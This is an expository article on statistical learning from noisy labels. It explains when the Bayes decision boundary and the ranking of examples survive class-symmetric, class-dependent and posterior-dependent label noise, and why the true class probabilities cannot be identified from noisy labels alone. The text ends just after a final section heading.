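# Learning the right decision boundary from noisy labels when the true class probabilities cannot be recovered

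## What do noisy labels reveal about the truth?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images or patient records, into categories. In supervised learning, an algorithm studies many examples, each an input paired with a label, and finds a rule for predicting the labels of new inputs. Wrong labels in these examples are called label noise. The labels come from radiologists, paid crowdworkers, survey respondents, sensors and sometimes other AI models, all of which make mistakes. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, cite an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Even ImageNet, a photograph collection long used to compare image classifiers, contains labeling errors.

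Someone who has only noisy labels might want to know which category is more likely for a given input, or how likely that category is. For an important family of labelling errors, unlimited noisy data are enough to determine the more likely category but not its probability.

### True labels, recorded labels and their probabilities

Each input x has a true label, which the learner never sees, and a recorded label, which appears in the dataset. Both labels are either 1 or 0. For a chest X-ray, 1 might mean pneumonia and 0 no pneumonia. The clean posterior η(x) is the probability that the true label is 1 given the input x. The noisy posterior η̃(x) is the same probability for the recorded label. With unlimited noisy data, the learner can determine η̃ exactly by observing how often the recorded label is 1 for each kind of input.

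Two flip rates relate the true label to the recorded one. At input x, ρ1(x) is the chance that a true 1 is recorded as a 0, and ρ0(x) is the chance that a true 0 is recorded as a 1.

A clean posterior of 0.7 reflects how little the input reveals about the class, even when every label is recorded correctly. Two patients can have indistinguishable X-rays when only one of them has pneumonia. A flawless annotator who knew the laboratory results would still record a 1 for about 70 in every 100 such images. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, separate this uncertainty from recording error and use "noise" only for the uncertainty that the labelling process adds. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, mostly assumes that the input completely determines the true label, so η is always 0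 or 1 and any disagreement among the labels recorded for one input counts as error. The example below shows how much this choice matters.

The Bayes classifier picks the more probable true class for each input, which is class 1 where η(x) is above one half and class 0 where it is below. No classifier has a lower error rate. The inputs where η(x) equals one half form the one-half boundary between its two decisions. Excess risk is a classifier's error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier. At an input with η(x) = 0.9, the Bayes classifier errs 10% of the time and the opposite choice errs 90% of the time, so the opposite choice adds 0.8 to the error rate at that input. In general it adds |2η(x) − 1|, and excess risk is the average of this quantity over all inputs, counted as zero where the two classifiers agree.

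A model can make optimal decisions even if its scores are not calibrated. Scores are calibrated if, among inputs with a score of p, a fraction p truly belong to class 1. For example, suppose a model gives 0.51 to every input with η above one half and 0.49 to every input with η below it. The model would match the Bayes classifier everywhere, but its scores would usually be far from calibrated.

Finally, a quantity is *identified* if the distribution of the observable data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. If a quantity is not identified, it stays unknown no matter how much data we collect.

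### How labels go wrong

The simplest model is random noise, in which every label flips with the same probability. For example, a clerk might mistype 2% of diagnoses, regardless of the diagnosis or the patient.

Class-dependent noise has one flip rate for each true class. For example, a blood test might miss 10% of infected patients and flag 3% of healthy ones, with neither rate varying among the patients in its group. Zhang and colleagues consider the model a fair description of much crowdsourced labelling, where workers systematically confuse certain classes. The two rates can be very unequal. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, cite findings that between 23% and 50% of food stamp recipients, depending on the survey, appear as non-recipients, and evidence that the opposite error is rare. They suggest that some recipients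 hide their participation out of shame, a motive that non-recipients lack.

Under input-dependent noise, the flip rates vary with the input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses medical image diagnosis as the standard example, because a poor or difficult image is more likely to get a wrong label. There is evidence that real errors behave like this. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a statistical test on Clothing1M, a large dataset of clothing images with real labelling errors. The test rejected the hypothesis that the noise is unrelated to the input.

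The literature calls this last model "instance-dependent noise", but papers use the term differently. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) applies it to flip rates that depend on both the input and the true class. Menon and colleagues use it for the narrower case of class-symmetric noise, in which the flip rate f(x) varies with the input but is the same for both true classes. For example, a crowdworker might mistake a cat for a dog as easily as a dog for a cat in a blurred photograph, but rarely confuse the two in a sharp one.

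### The equation that links the two posteriors

A recorded 1 can come about in two ways. Either the true label is 1 and does not flip, which has probability η(x) times 1 − ρ1(x), or the true label is 0 and does flip, which has probability 1 − η(x) times ρ0(x). Adding the two gives

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ1(x)) η(x) + ρ0(x) (1 − η(x)).

If the flip rates were known, one could simply solve for the clean posterior:

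η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ0(x)) / (1 − ρ1(x) − ρ0(x)).

Menon and colleagues prove both forms assuming that the two flip rates sum to less than one at every input. If they summed to exactly one, the first equation would reduce to η̃ = ρ0, and the recorded label would carry no information about the true one. If they summed to more than one, a higher η would produce a lower η̃.

Under class-symmetric noise both flip rates equal f(x). The equation becomes η̃ = η + f − 2fη, and subtracting one half from each side gives

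η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) (η(x) − 1/2).

The noise multiplies the clean posterior's distance from one half by 1 − 2f. A flip rate of 0.25 halves the distance, and a flip rate of 0.4 cuts it to a fifth. As long as f is below one half, the multiplier is positive and η̃ falls on the same side of one half as η, so the decision does not change, at least for this kind of noise.

### Three worlds behind one number

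Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 chest X-rays that no model could distinguish, each with one recorded label, and 700 of the labels are 1. The noisy posterior is 0.7, which is 0.2 above one half. Three quite different situations could produce this posterior.

| Clean posterior η | Flip rate f | True 1, recorded 1 | True 1, recorded 0 | True 0, recorded 1 | True 0, recorded 0 | All recorded 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
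| 1 | 0.3 | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 675 | 225 | 25 | 75 | 700 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 |

With η = 1, every patient has pneumonia and the annotators miss three cases in ten. With η = 0.9, 100 patients are healthy and 250 labels are wrong. With η = 0.7, 300 patients are healthy and the annotators make no mistakes. Pneumonia is the more likely diagnosis in all three scenarios, so the Bayes classifier predicts pneumonia each time. But a doctor weighing a treatment with serious side effects would want to know whether 0, 100 or 300 patients are healthy.

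A model that fits the recorded labels perfectly outputs 0.7 in each world. That score is calibrated if η is 0.7 and underconfident otherwise.

More labels of the same kind do not help distinguish the three worlds. Going from a thousand labels to a million shrinks the standard error of the estimated noisy posterior from about 1.4 percentage points to about 0.05, but the noisy posterior is 0.7 in all three worlds. Someone who initially gave each world a one-third chance would still do so after a million labels. Separating the worlds requires a different kind of data, such as several labels for each input or outside measurements of the labellers' accuracy. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) puts the minimum at three labels per input when there are two classes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) relies on outside accuracy measurements for panels of language-model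 raters.

An argument in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains why more than one world fits the same noisy labels. Suppose the labels are flipped in two stages. The recorded labels don't show where the truth ends and the noise begins, so the first stage can be counted as part of the truth. For example, suppose the true class probability is η = 1 and the flip rate is f = 0.3. Flipping 10% of labels in the first stage and 25% in the second leaves 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% flipped overall. Counting the first stage as truth gives the world with η = 0.9 and f = 0.25. Counting both stages as truth gives η = 0.7 with perfect annotators.

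### One equation, at least two unknowns

The example reflects a general problem. At each input, the noisy data give one number, η̃(x), and so one equation. With class-symmetric noise, that equation has two unknowns, η(x) and f(x). With unequal flip rates, it has three. Adding inputs does not help if the flip rate may differ at each one, because a hundred inputs then give a hundred equations and at least two hundred unknowns. The gap between equations and unknowns grows with the number of classes. *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding* (2021) counts K × K flip probabilities per input for K classes. The probabilities for each true class must sum to one, so K(K − 1) of them are free. With ten classes, each input therefore gives 9 equations for 99 unknowns, of which 90 are flip probabilities and 9 are class probabilities.

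Assuming a constant flip rate across inputs is almost, but not quite, enough to identify the clean posterior. Suppose the noisy posterior ranges from 0.26 to 0.74 over the whole dataset. The data could come from perfect labels and a clean posterior with that same range, or from a constant flip rate of 0.1 and a clean posterior that ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Zhang and colleagues give a similar construction for class-dependent noise. They mix a small share of class 0 into the population of class 1, adjust the flip rates to compensate, and get the same observed distribution.

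How bad can it get without any symmetry? Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, show that every clean posterior is compatible with every noisy one. Imagine annotators who never look at the X-ray and write a 1 with probability η̃(x). Their records match the data whatever the truth is. One might object that such annotators are absurd, and that the usual condition excludes them, since their flip rates are 1 − η̃ and η̃, which sum to exactly one. The condition turns out to buy very little. Pick any clean posterior η and a small positive number s, and set

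ρ0 = η̃ − sη and ρ1 = (1 − η̃) − s(1 − η).

These rates sum to 1 − s, which is below one, and substituting them into the linking equation gives η̃. (This works whenever η̃ is neither 0 nor 1 and s is small enough that neither rate is negative.) With η̃ = 0.7, η = 0.2 and s = 0.25, the rates are ρ0 = 0.65 and ρ1 = 0.1. Of the 1,000 X-rays, 200 are from patients with pneumonia, and the annotators record 180 of these correctly. They also record pneumonia for 520 of the 800 healthy patients, so the total is again 700, but this time the majority label is wrong.

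So even if labels carry some information about the truth, they do not guarantee the right decision. Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020) state in *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* that without any assumption about how the errors arise, we cannot say anything about the distribution of the truth. Mondal and Wang start from the same difficulty and look for bounds on the true probability instead of a single value.

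### The range that class-symmetric noise leaves open

Class-symmetric noise below one half does give a bound, and only on one side. Rearranging its equation gives

η(x) − 1/2 = (η̃(x) − 1/2) / (1 − 2f(x)).

The divisor is above zero and at most one, so the clean posterior η is on the same side of one half as the noisy posterior η̃, and at least as far from one half. This means η is between η̃ and 1 (inclusive) if η̃ is above one half, between 0 and η̃ (inclusive) if η̃ is below one half, and exactly one half if η̃ is.

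Every η in the range is consistent with the data, because a flip rate of f = (η − η̃)/(2η − 1) would produce the observed η̃. For example, when η̃ = 0.7, the candidate η = 0.9 gives f = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, as in the table. With unlimited data, a model trained on labels with this kind of noise may therefore be underconfident about the true label but never overconfident.

The width of the range equals the distance from η̃ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, which is also the largest flip rate consistent with the data at that input. If the noisy posterior is 0.98, the true posterior lies between 0.98 and 1, but if it is 0.51, the true posterior could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1. The true posterior is therefore least determined for inputs just beside the one-half boundary.

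Finkelstein and colleagues derive a range of the same form for the overall frequency of a hidden binary variable when errors are equally likely in both directions. Because they allow flip rates above one half, they also get a second interval, which mirrors the first around one half. If the observed frequency is 0.7 and nothing else is known, the true frequency can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1 or from 0 to 0.3. Assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong, whichever class is true, rules out the second interval and removes the doubt about the decision.

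Their result also shows that the range of possible clean posteriors depends on whether the flip rate can vary between groups. Suppose the same annotators label a second group of X-rays, with the same flip rate, and record a 1 for 95% of them. A flip rate above 0.05 would have produced more than 5% 0s, so f is at most 0.05, and the clean posterior for the first group is at most (0.7 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.72. If the flip rate can differ between the two groups, the second group's labels don't limit the flip rate in the first, and the range goes back to 0.7 to 1.

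## When does the one-half boundary survive label noise?

Under class-symmetric noise with a flip rate below one half, the range of possible clean posteriors for each input never crosses one half. A learner with enough noisy labels can therefore find the Bayes classifier without learning the true class probabilities. But if annotators mislabel one class more often than the other, the boundary can move, even when they are usually right about both classes.

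### Equal flip rates

The proof starts from the centred equation for class-symmetric noise:

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) (η(x) − 1/2).

Suppose f(x) is below one half at every input. Then 1 − 2f(x) is positive, so η̃(x) − 1/2 has the same sign as η(x) − 1/2. If η(x) is exactly one half, both differences are zero, and either decision is wrong half the time. A classifier that picks the more common recorded label at every input is therefore a Bayes classifier for the true labels.

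This argument treats each input separately. The flip rate can be 0.05 for one image and 0.45 for a very similar one, and nobody needs to know either number. (Such differences can change how the two images rank against each other, but not which side of one half either is on.)

When the flip rate is exactly one half, the multiplier is zero, so η̃ is one half whatever η is. If this happens for 5% of inputs, the noisy labels give no information about the right decision for those inputs, but they still determine it for the other 95%.

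When the flip rate is above one half, the multiplier is negative, so the decision reverses. Suppose a labelling website swaps its "yes" and "no" buttons for one batch of X-rays, and 90% of the labels in that batch are wrong. An image with η = 0.9 then has η̃ = 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.18. If every batch had this problem, we could reverse all the decisions. But if the batch makes up a tenth of the data and the other labels are perfect, only 9% of all labels are wrong, and a classifier trained on them still reverses the decision for every image in the batch. The flip rate therefore has to be below one half at each input, not just on average.

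### Which losses keep the same optimum

An algorithm rarely has many labels for the same input, so it fits a model that gives each input a score v. It adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty, called the risk. The loss function sets the penalty, which is ℓ1(v) when the label is 1 and ℓ0(v) when it is 0. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so its risk is the error rate.

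Menon and colleagues, whose 2016 paper appeared in a journal in 2018, prove that the optimal scores survive class-symmetric noise for any loss whose two penalties sum to a constant:

ℓ1(v) + ℓ0(v) = C for every score v.

The 0-1 loss qualifies with C = 1, because any decision is wrong for exactly one of the two labels. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) shows that the sigmoid, ramp and probit losses, which are more gradual versions of the 0-1 loss, also qualify. The log loss used to train most neural networks does not qualify, because its penalty for a confident mistake grows without limit while its penalty for a correct answer cannot fall below zero, so the two cannot add up to a constant.

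To see why the constant sum matters, take the average noisy penalty at one input and substitute η̃ = (1 − 2f)η + f:

η̃ ℓ1(v) + (1 − η̃) ℓ0(v) = (1 − 2f) [η ℓ1(v) + (1 − η) ℓ0(v)] + f [ℓ1(v) + ℓ0(v)].

The first square bracket is the average penalty under the true labels. The second equals C, so it does not depend on the score. Rearranging gives

clean penalty = noisy penalty / (1 − 2f) − fC / (1 − 2f).

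The clean risk is therefore the noisy risk with each input reweighted by 1/(1 − 2f), minus a constant. An input with a flip rate of 0.4 should count five times as much as one with perfect labels. These weights are unknown, but a sufficiently flexible model does not need them because it can fit the best score for each input separately. Multiplying all the penalties at an input by five does not change which score has the lowest penalty.

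With a less flexible model, the missing weights can matter. Suppose 600 blurred photographs all show cats and 400 sharp ones all show dogs. Annotators mislabel 40% of the blurred photographs and none of the sharp ones. If a model must give the same answer for all 1,000, it should answer "cat", which is wrong 400 times, while "dog" is wrong 600 times. But the recorded labels contain 360 cats and 640 dogs, so "dog" makes fewer errors when measured against them.

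Counting each blurred photograph five times fixes this. "Cat" disagrees with 240 blurred labels and 400 sharp ones, for a weighted total of 1,600. "Dog" disagrees with 360 blurred labels, for a total of 1,800. Subtracting the constant, here 1,200, recovers the true error counts of 400 and 600.

If the flip rate f is the same everywhere, all the weights are equal and even a crude model is safe. Every classifier's noisy error rate is 1 − 2f times its true error rate, plus f. With f = 0.2, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% have noisy error rates of 23% and 26%, so the more accurate classifier still has the lower noisy error rate. Diochnos describes this as noise that preserves the expected ordering of hypotheses.

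### Earlier results for separable data

Data are separable if some classifier in the family under consideration makes no mistakes on the true labels. The weights are harmless here too, because the perfect classifier is the best choice at every input, which leaves no trade-offs between inputs for the weights to distort. In the photograph example, a model that could tell blurred from sharp would classify every photograph correctly, with or without reweighting.

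*Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) shows that minimising the 0-1 loss tolerates noise that varies with the input, while minimising the squared loss tolerates only a constant flip rate. The result for varying noise requires the best classifier to make no errors on clean data. Ghosh and colleagues extend this result to the sigmoid, ramp and probit losses, if a parameter of the loss is large enough.

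They also prove a bound for data that are not separable. For a constant-sum loss and any family of models, training on noisy labels gives a clean risk of at most

(lowest clean risk in the family) / (1 − 2 × highest flip rate).

The bound is zero when the lowest clean risk is zero, but otherwise it can be loose. For example, with a lowest clean risk of 5% and flip rates up to 0.4, it allows a risk of 25%. Menon and colleagues point out that a bound of this form cannot show that a classifier approaches the best possible one as the amount of data grows. Their own result covers data that are not separable, but it requires a flexible model.

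Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, study the case where a flat boundary, such as a straight line in two dimensions, perfectly separates the true classes. They observe that this separator is still the Bayes classifier if an adversary picks a different flip rate for each input, as long as the rates stay below one half. But they also construct examples in which a standard method, minimising the hinge loss over linear classifiers, never finds the separator however much data it gets. Their own algorithm finds it in a reasonable running time, but they prove this only for flip rates below about two in a million.

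The hinge loss fails here because the model is restricted to flat boundaries. Menon and colleagues note that with a flexible enough model, a suitable loss leads to the right classifier even without the constant-sum property. The log loss, for example, is minimized by the noisy posterior, which is on the correct side of one half.

### Unequal flip rates can reverse the decision

So far the flip rate has been the same for both classes. Unequal rates can move the one-half boundary even when both are below one half and annotators are therefore right more often than wrong about each class.

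Take 1,000 indistinguishable X-rays, of which 600 come from patients with pneumonia, so η = 0.6. The annotators miss 30% of the pneumonia cases and never raise a false alarm, so ρ1 = 0.3 and ρ0 = 0. They record pneumonia for 420 patients:

η̃ = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.42.

Of the 1,000 labels, 820 are correct. But most recorded labels are now 0, so a classifier that fits them perfectly calls all these patients healthy. It misclassifies 60% of the patients, whereas the Bayes classifier misclassifies 40%.

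The food stamp surveys that Mondal and Wang discuss have errors of roughly this kind. If 23% of recipients appear as non-recipients and nobody makes the opposite error, then in any group where the true share of recipients is between 50% and about 65%, most people receive food stamps but most are recorded as non-recipients. If half of recipients appear as non-recipients, the recorded share is only 50% even in a group made up entirely of recipients.

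### The exact condition

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, work out exactly when the decision survives. To derive their condition, write the general linking equation as η̃ = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)η + ρ0 and subtract one half from both sides:

η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)(η − 1/2) + (ρ0 − ρ1)/2.

The first term is the true signal, shrunk by the noise. The second is a shift that appears only when the flip rates differ. Taking the first term out as a common factor gives

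η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)(η − 1/2) × [1 − (ρ1 − ρ0) / ((2η − 1)(1 − ρ0 − ρ1))].

Assume, as before, that the flip rates sum to less than one. Then 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 is positive, and η̃ is on the same side of one half as η exactly when the square bracket is positive. That is the condition:

(ρ1 − ρ0) / [(2η − 1)(1 − ρ0 − ρ1)] < 1.

The ratio must be below one at every input where η is not one half, except on a set of inputs with total probability zero. If the ratio equals one, η̃ is one half and both noisy labels are equally likely. If it is above one, the decision reverses.

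In the X-ray example, the ratio is 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.14 ≈ 2.1, so the condition fails. The table shows how the same annotators' errors affect other clean posteriors.

| Clean posterior η | Noisy posterior η̃ | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.28 | −2.1 | survives |
| 0.52 | 0.364 | 10.7 | reverses |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 2.1 | reverses |
| 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.86 | survives |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.54 | survives |

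The decision reverses for clean posteriors between 0.5 and about 0.71. Below 0.5 the ratio is negative and the condition always holds, because missed cases push the noisy posterior further towards the correct answer, "healthy". In general, a difference in flip rates does not change the decision where it favours the more likely class. It can still make a model overconfident, which class-symmetric noise never does. For example, with η = 0.6, ρ0 = 0.3 and ρ1 = 0, the noisy posterior is 0.72.

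With equal flip rates the numerator is zero, so the condition holds everywhere and we recover the result for class-symmetric noise.

If the flip rates are known, unequal rates are easy to correct for. Setting η to one half in the equation above shows that the true boundary is where the noisy posterior equals 1/2 + (ρ0 − ρ1)/2. In the example this threshold is 0.35, and the noisy posterior of 0.42 is above it, so the corrected decision is pneumonia. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* uses a shifted threshold of this kind. Its method estimates the flip rates from a small sample in which every case has both a noisy label and an expert's label, and the noisy posterior from a much larger noisy dataset.

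### Why small differences matter near the boundary

For an input with η above one half, the condition becomes

ρ1 − ρ0 < (2η − 1)(1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

Suppose the two flip rates sum to 0.3. At η = 0.9, the decision survives if ρ1 exceeds ρ0 by less than 0.56, which always holds because the difference can't be more than 0.3. The limit falls to 0.14 at η = 0.6 and to 0.014 at η = 0.51. Unequal flip rates shift the noisy posterior by (ρ0 − ρ1)/2 whatever the value of η, but the term that keeps the decision correct, (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)(η − 1/2), shrinks to zero as η approaches one half. A higher total flip rate also shrinks this term, which tightens the limit further.

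For the boundary to survive, the two flip rates must be equal where η is one half, provided that inputs come arbitrarily close to the boundary from both sides and the rates change gradually from one input to the next. If they differ there, the decision reverses for some inputs on one side. Class-dependent noise with two different constant rates therefore always moves the boundary in such data.

The reversed decisions may add little error, though. The condition implies that a decision can reverse only where |2η − 1| is at most |ρ1 − ρ0| / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1). A wrong decision at an input raises the error rate there by |2η − 1|, so the same bound limits the added error. With flip rates of 0.16 and 0.14, reversals add at most 0.02/0.7, or about 3 percentage points, to the error rate at any input. With flip rates of 0.3 and 0, they can add up to 43 points.

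At the other extreme, the input fully determines the true label. If η = 1, the condition simplifies to ρ1 < 1/2, and if η = 0, it simplifies to ρ0 < 1/2. So when the true label is certain, annotators only need to be right more often than wrong about each class. That is no longer enough when inputs are ambiguous, because errors on one class can then reverse a narrow majority.

### Massart and Tsybakov noise

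Much of learning theory assumes that each input has only one possible true label. Only the flip rate for that label then matters, so the noise is in effect class-symmetric. Two standard noise models differ in how close this rate can get to one half.

Massart noise keeps the probability of flipping a label at or below a fixed limit that is less than one half. Awasthi and colleagues define it in two equivalent ways. In the first, a linear separator determines the true labels and an adversary flips each one with probability at most (1 − β)/2, where β is a positive constant. In the second, the probabilities of the two recorded labels differ by at least β at every input, so |2η̃ − 1| ≥ β. If β = 0.2, for example, the flip probability is at most 0.4, and the more common recorded label at each input has a probability of at least 0.6.

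The two definitions agree only because the true label is certain. When the true label is uncertain, class-symmetric noise gives |2η̃ − 1| = (1 − 2f)|2η − 1|, which can be small even if no label is wrong. For example, an input with η = 0.55 and perfect labels has |2η̃ − 1| = 0.1, which violates the condition for β = 0.2.

Tsybakov noise lets the flip rate approach one half, but limits how often it comes close. For certain true labels, the requirement is that

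P(f(X) ≥ 1/2 − t) ≤ C t^q for every t > 0,

where X is a randomly drawn input and C and q are positive constants. With C = 1 and q = 1, at most 10% of inputs have a flip rate of 0.4 or more, and at most 1% have a rate of 0.49 or more. With q = 2, these limits fall to 1% and 0.01%.

Papers usually state this condition for a posterior instead of a flip rate. For example, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires P(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C t^q. This limits how many patients are truly ambiguous, but not how often annotators make mistakes.

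Both kinds of noise preserve the Bayes classifier. Under Tsybakov noise, letting t go to zero shows that f reaches one half only on a set of inputs with probability zero. The two kinds differ in how much evidence a decision needs. If the true label is 1 and f = 0.4, the noisy posterior is 0.6, which is two standard errors above one half after 100 labels. If f = 0.49, the noisy posterior is 0.51, and reaching two standard errors takes 10,000 labels.

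When flip rates are unequal, a clean posterior η that stays away from one half also helps preserve decisions. If η is never between 0.3 and 0.7 and the flip rates always sum to 0.3, no decision changes as long as the rates differ by less than 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The Tsybakov condition on η allows some decisions to reverse but limits how many. With C = 1, q = 1 and flip rates of 0.16 and 0.14, decisions can reverse only for inputs with η within about 0.014 of one half, which make up at most about 1.4% of all inputs.

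### Noisy labels cannot show whether the condition holds

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 indistinguishable X-rays, and each records pneumonia for 420 of them. At the first hospital, η is 0.4 and both flip rates are 0.1, which gives 360 correct and 60 false pneumonia labels. At the second, η is 0.6, ρ1 is 0.3 and ρ0 is 0, as in the earlier example. The condition holds at the first hospital and fails at the second. Their noisy labels have the same distribution, so no statistical test on those labels can tell the hospitals apart.

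The condition can never be refuted from noisy labels alone, because the labels in any noisy dataset could all be correct, in which case η equals η̃ and the condition holds. It can't be confirmed from them either, because unless η̃ is 0 or 1, the earlier construction with unequal flip rates can produce the same labels from a clean posterior on the other side of one half.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show that the problem remains even when the clean data are unusually convenient. Their example has three inputs, a, b and c. The true label is certainly 1 at a and certainly 0 at c. Inputs like these, called anchor points, reveal the flip rates when the rates are constant. At b there are two possibilities. With one choice of the numbers in their construction, either η = 0.625 and annotators miss a fifth of the true 1s, or η = 0.375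 and they mislabel a fifth of the true 0s. The noisy posterior at b is one half in both cases:

0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5.

The noisy data are identical even though the correct decisions at b are opposite. Anchor points do not help, because the flip rates at a and c need not apply at b. The authors conclude that for any method that uses only noisy labels, and any amount of data, the expected excess risk is at least ρ/16 in some case. Here ρ is the largest allowed sum of the two flip rates, so for ρ = 0.4 the bound is 2.5 percentage points.

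Even if we knew that the noise was class-symmetric, the mirror-image range that Finkelstein and colleagues derive would remain possible. In that range, f is above one half and the correct decision is the opposite one. The assumption that f is below one half must therefore rest on information other than the noisy labels.

Rough outside knowledge of the flip rates can still settle many decisions. Suppose an audit shows that neither flip rate exceeds some number r below one half, but not how the two rates compare. If η is above one half, then η̃ is at least (1 − r)η, which is above (1 − r)/2. Similarly, if η is below one half, then η̃ is below (1 + r)/2. The decision is therefore in doubt only when the noisy posterior lies between these two values. With r = 0.3, the doubtful range is 0.35 to 0.65, so a noisy posterior of 0.7 guarantees that class 1 is more likely, while 0.42 leaves either class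 possible. If we know only that both flip rates are below one half, the decision is certain only where the noisy posterior is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75.

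## What survives when errors depend only on how uncertain the true label is?

A hospital with a backlog of X-rays may want its radiologists to read the most likely pneumonia cases first. To do this, it needs to rank patients correctly by their probability of pneumonia, but it doesn't need the probabilities themselves. A model can make every yes-or-no decision correctly and still rank the patients incorrectly.

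Take two groups of X-rays with class-symmetric noise. In the first, η is 0.9, but inexperienced annotators mislabel 40% of the images. In the second, η is 0.7 and expert annotators make no mistakes. The noisy posteriors are

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58 and 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.70.

Both are above one half, so both decisions are right. But a model that fits these labels perfectly puts the second group ahead of the first, because the noise shrinks only the first group's distance from one half. (A flip rate below 0.25 in the first group would have been harmless, since 0.4 × (1 − 2f) would then have stayed above 0.2.)

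In this example, the flip rate depends on who labelled the image. If it instead depends only on how uncertain the true label is, and annotators err most on the most uncertain images, then the noisy class probabilities rank the images in the same order as the true ones.

### Annotators who err most on hard cases

Under posterior-dependent noise, the flip rates depend on the input only through the clean posterior η, so annotators mislabel any two examples with the same η at the same rates. A natural further assumption is that these rates are highest near η = 1/2. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) argues that crowdsourced labels fit this pattern, because annotators tend to agree on typical examples but label ambiguous ones almost at random. A constant flip rate instead describes annotators who answer without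 looking at the example. If a pool contains both kinds of annotator in fixed proportions, its overall flip rate still falls as examples get easier, but less steeply.

*Learning Probabilistically Consistent Linear Threshold Functions* (Bylander, 1997) contains an early version of the idea. As Menon and colleagues describe its model, a flat boundary separates the true classes perfectly, labels never become less reliable with distance from the boundary, and inputs at the same distance on opposite sides have equally reliable labels. Du and Cai studied a similar model in 2015 and called it boundary-consistent noise.

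In both models the true label is certain, so η is always 0 or 1 and does not show how hard an input is. X-rays on the pneumonia side of the boundary all have η = 1, whether they are close to it or far from it. Menon and colleagues therefore let the flip rates depend on a score s(x), which can differ between inputs with the same η. In Bylander's model the score is the signed distance from the boundary. When η takes many values, the score can be η itself, which gives posterior-dependent noise.

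Write the flip rates as ρ1(x) = g1(s(x)) and ρ0(x) = g0(s(x)). As before, they must sum to less than one at every input. The generalised boundary-consistent model adds three conditions:

1. The score respects the true order: if η(x) < η(x′), then s(x) < s(x′).
2. Neither g1 nor g0 falls as the score rises to the point where η crosses one half, and neither rises after that point.
3. The difference g1(s) − g0(s) never increases as the score rises.

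Under the second condition, errors are most common in the hardest cases. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, call the third condition "more opaque", but it also has a plausible interpretation. It requires missed cases to become rarer relative to false alarms as X-rays look more like pneumonia. This fits annotators who judge by appearance, missing pneumonia when the X-ray looks healthy and raising false alarms when a healthy patient's X-ray looks ill. The condition always holds if the two flip rates are equal or constant.

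### Why the order survives

We start with the class-symmetric case, where both flip rates equal f, and compare two inputs with η(x) < η(x′). The centred equation is η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2f)(η − 1/2).

Two inputs keep their order if their clean posteriors lie on opposite sides of one half, or if either posterior equals one half. This is because class-symmetric noise with a rate below one half never moves a posterior across one half or onto it.

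If both clean posteriors are above one half, x′ is the easier case, so f(x′) is at most f(x). Its multiplier is therefore at least as large as that of x, and its distance from one half is larger, so

(1 − 2f(x′)) (η(x′) − 1/2) > (1 − 2f(x)) (η(x) − 1/2),

and η̃(x′) is above η̃(x). If both are below one half, x is the easier case, and the same argument shows that it stays further below one half than x′.

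For example, suppose the flip rate falls linearly from 0.4 at η = 0.5 to 0 at η = 1. Clean posteriors of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 then become noisy posteriors of 0.536, 0.604 and 0.836, which are in the same order.

Menon and colleagues prove that the order also survives when the flip rates differ by class, as long as the three conditions hold. Their proof goes through several cases, but the general equation from the previous section gives a quicker one:

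η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)(η − 1/2) + (ρ0 − ρ1)/2.

The first term is larger for the input with the larger η, by the argument above with ρ0 + ρ1 in place of 2f. The second term is at least as large for that input as for the other, by the third condition. The sum therefore puts the two inputs in the same order as η does.

Without the third condition, the order can reverse. For example, annotators might never miss pneumonia but raise false alarms for 40% of healthy patients when η is at most one half, and for none when it is higher. This satisfies the first two conditions. But an X-ray with η = 0.49 then has a noisy posterior of 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.51 ≈ 0.69, which is higher than the 0.6 of an X-ray with η = 0.6. If the annotators instead miss 40% of pneumonia cases when η is at most one half, and make no other mistakes, the third condition holds. The noisy posteriors are then about 0.29 and 0.6,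 in the right order.

### Boundary, order and scale

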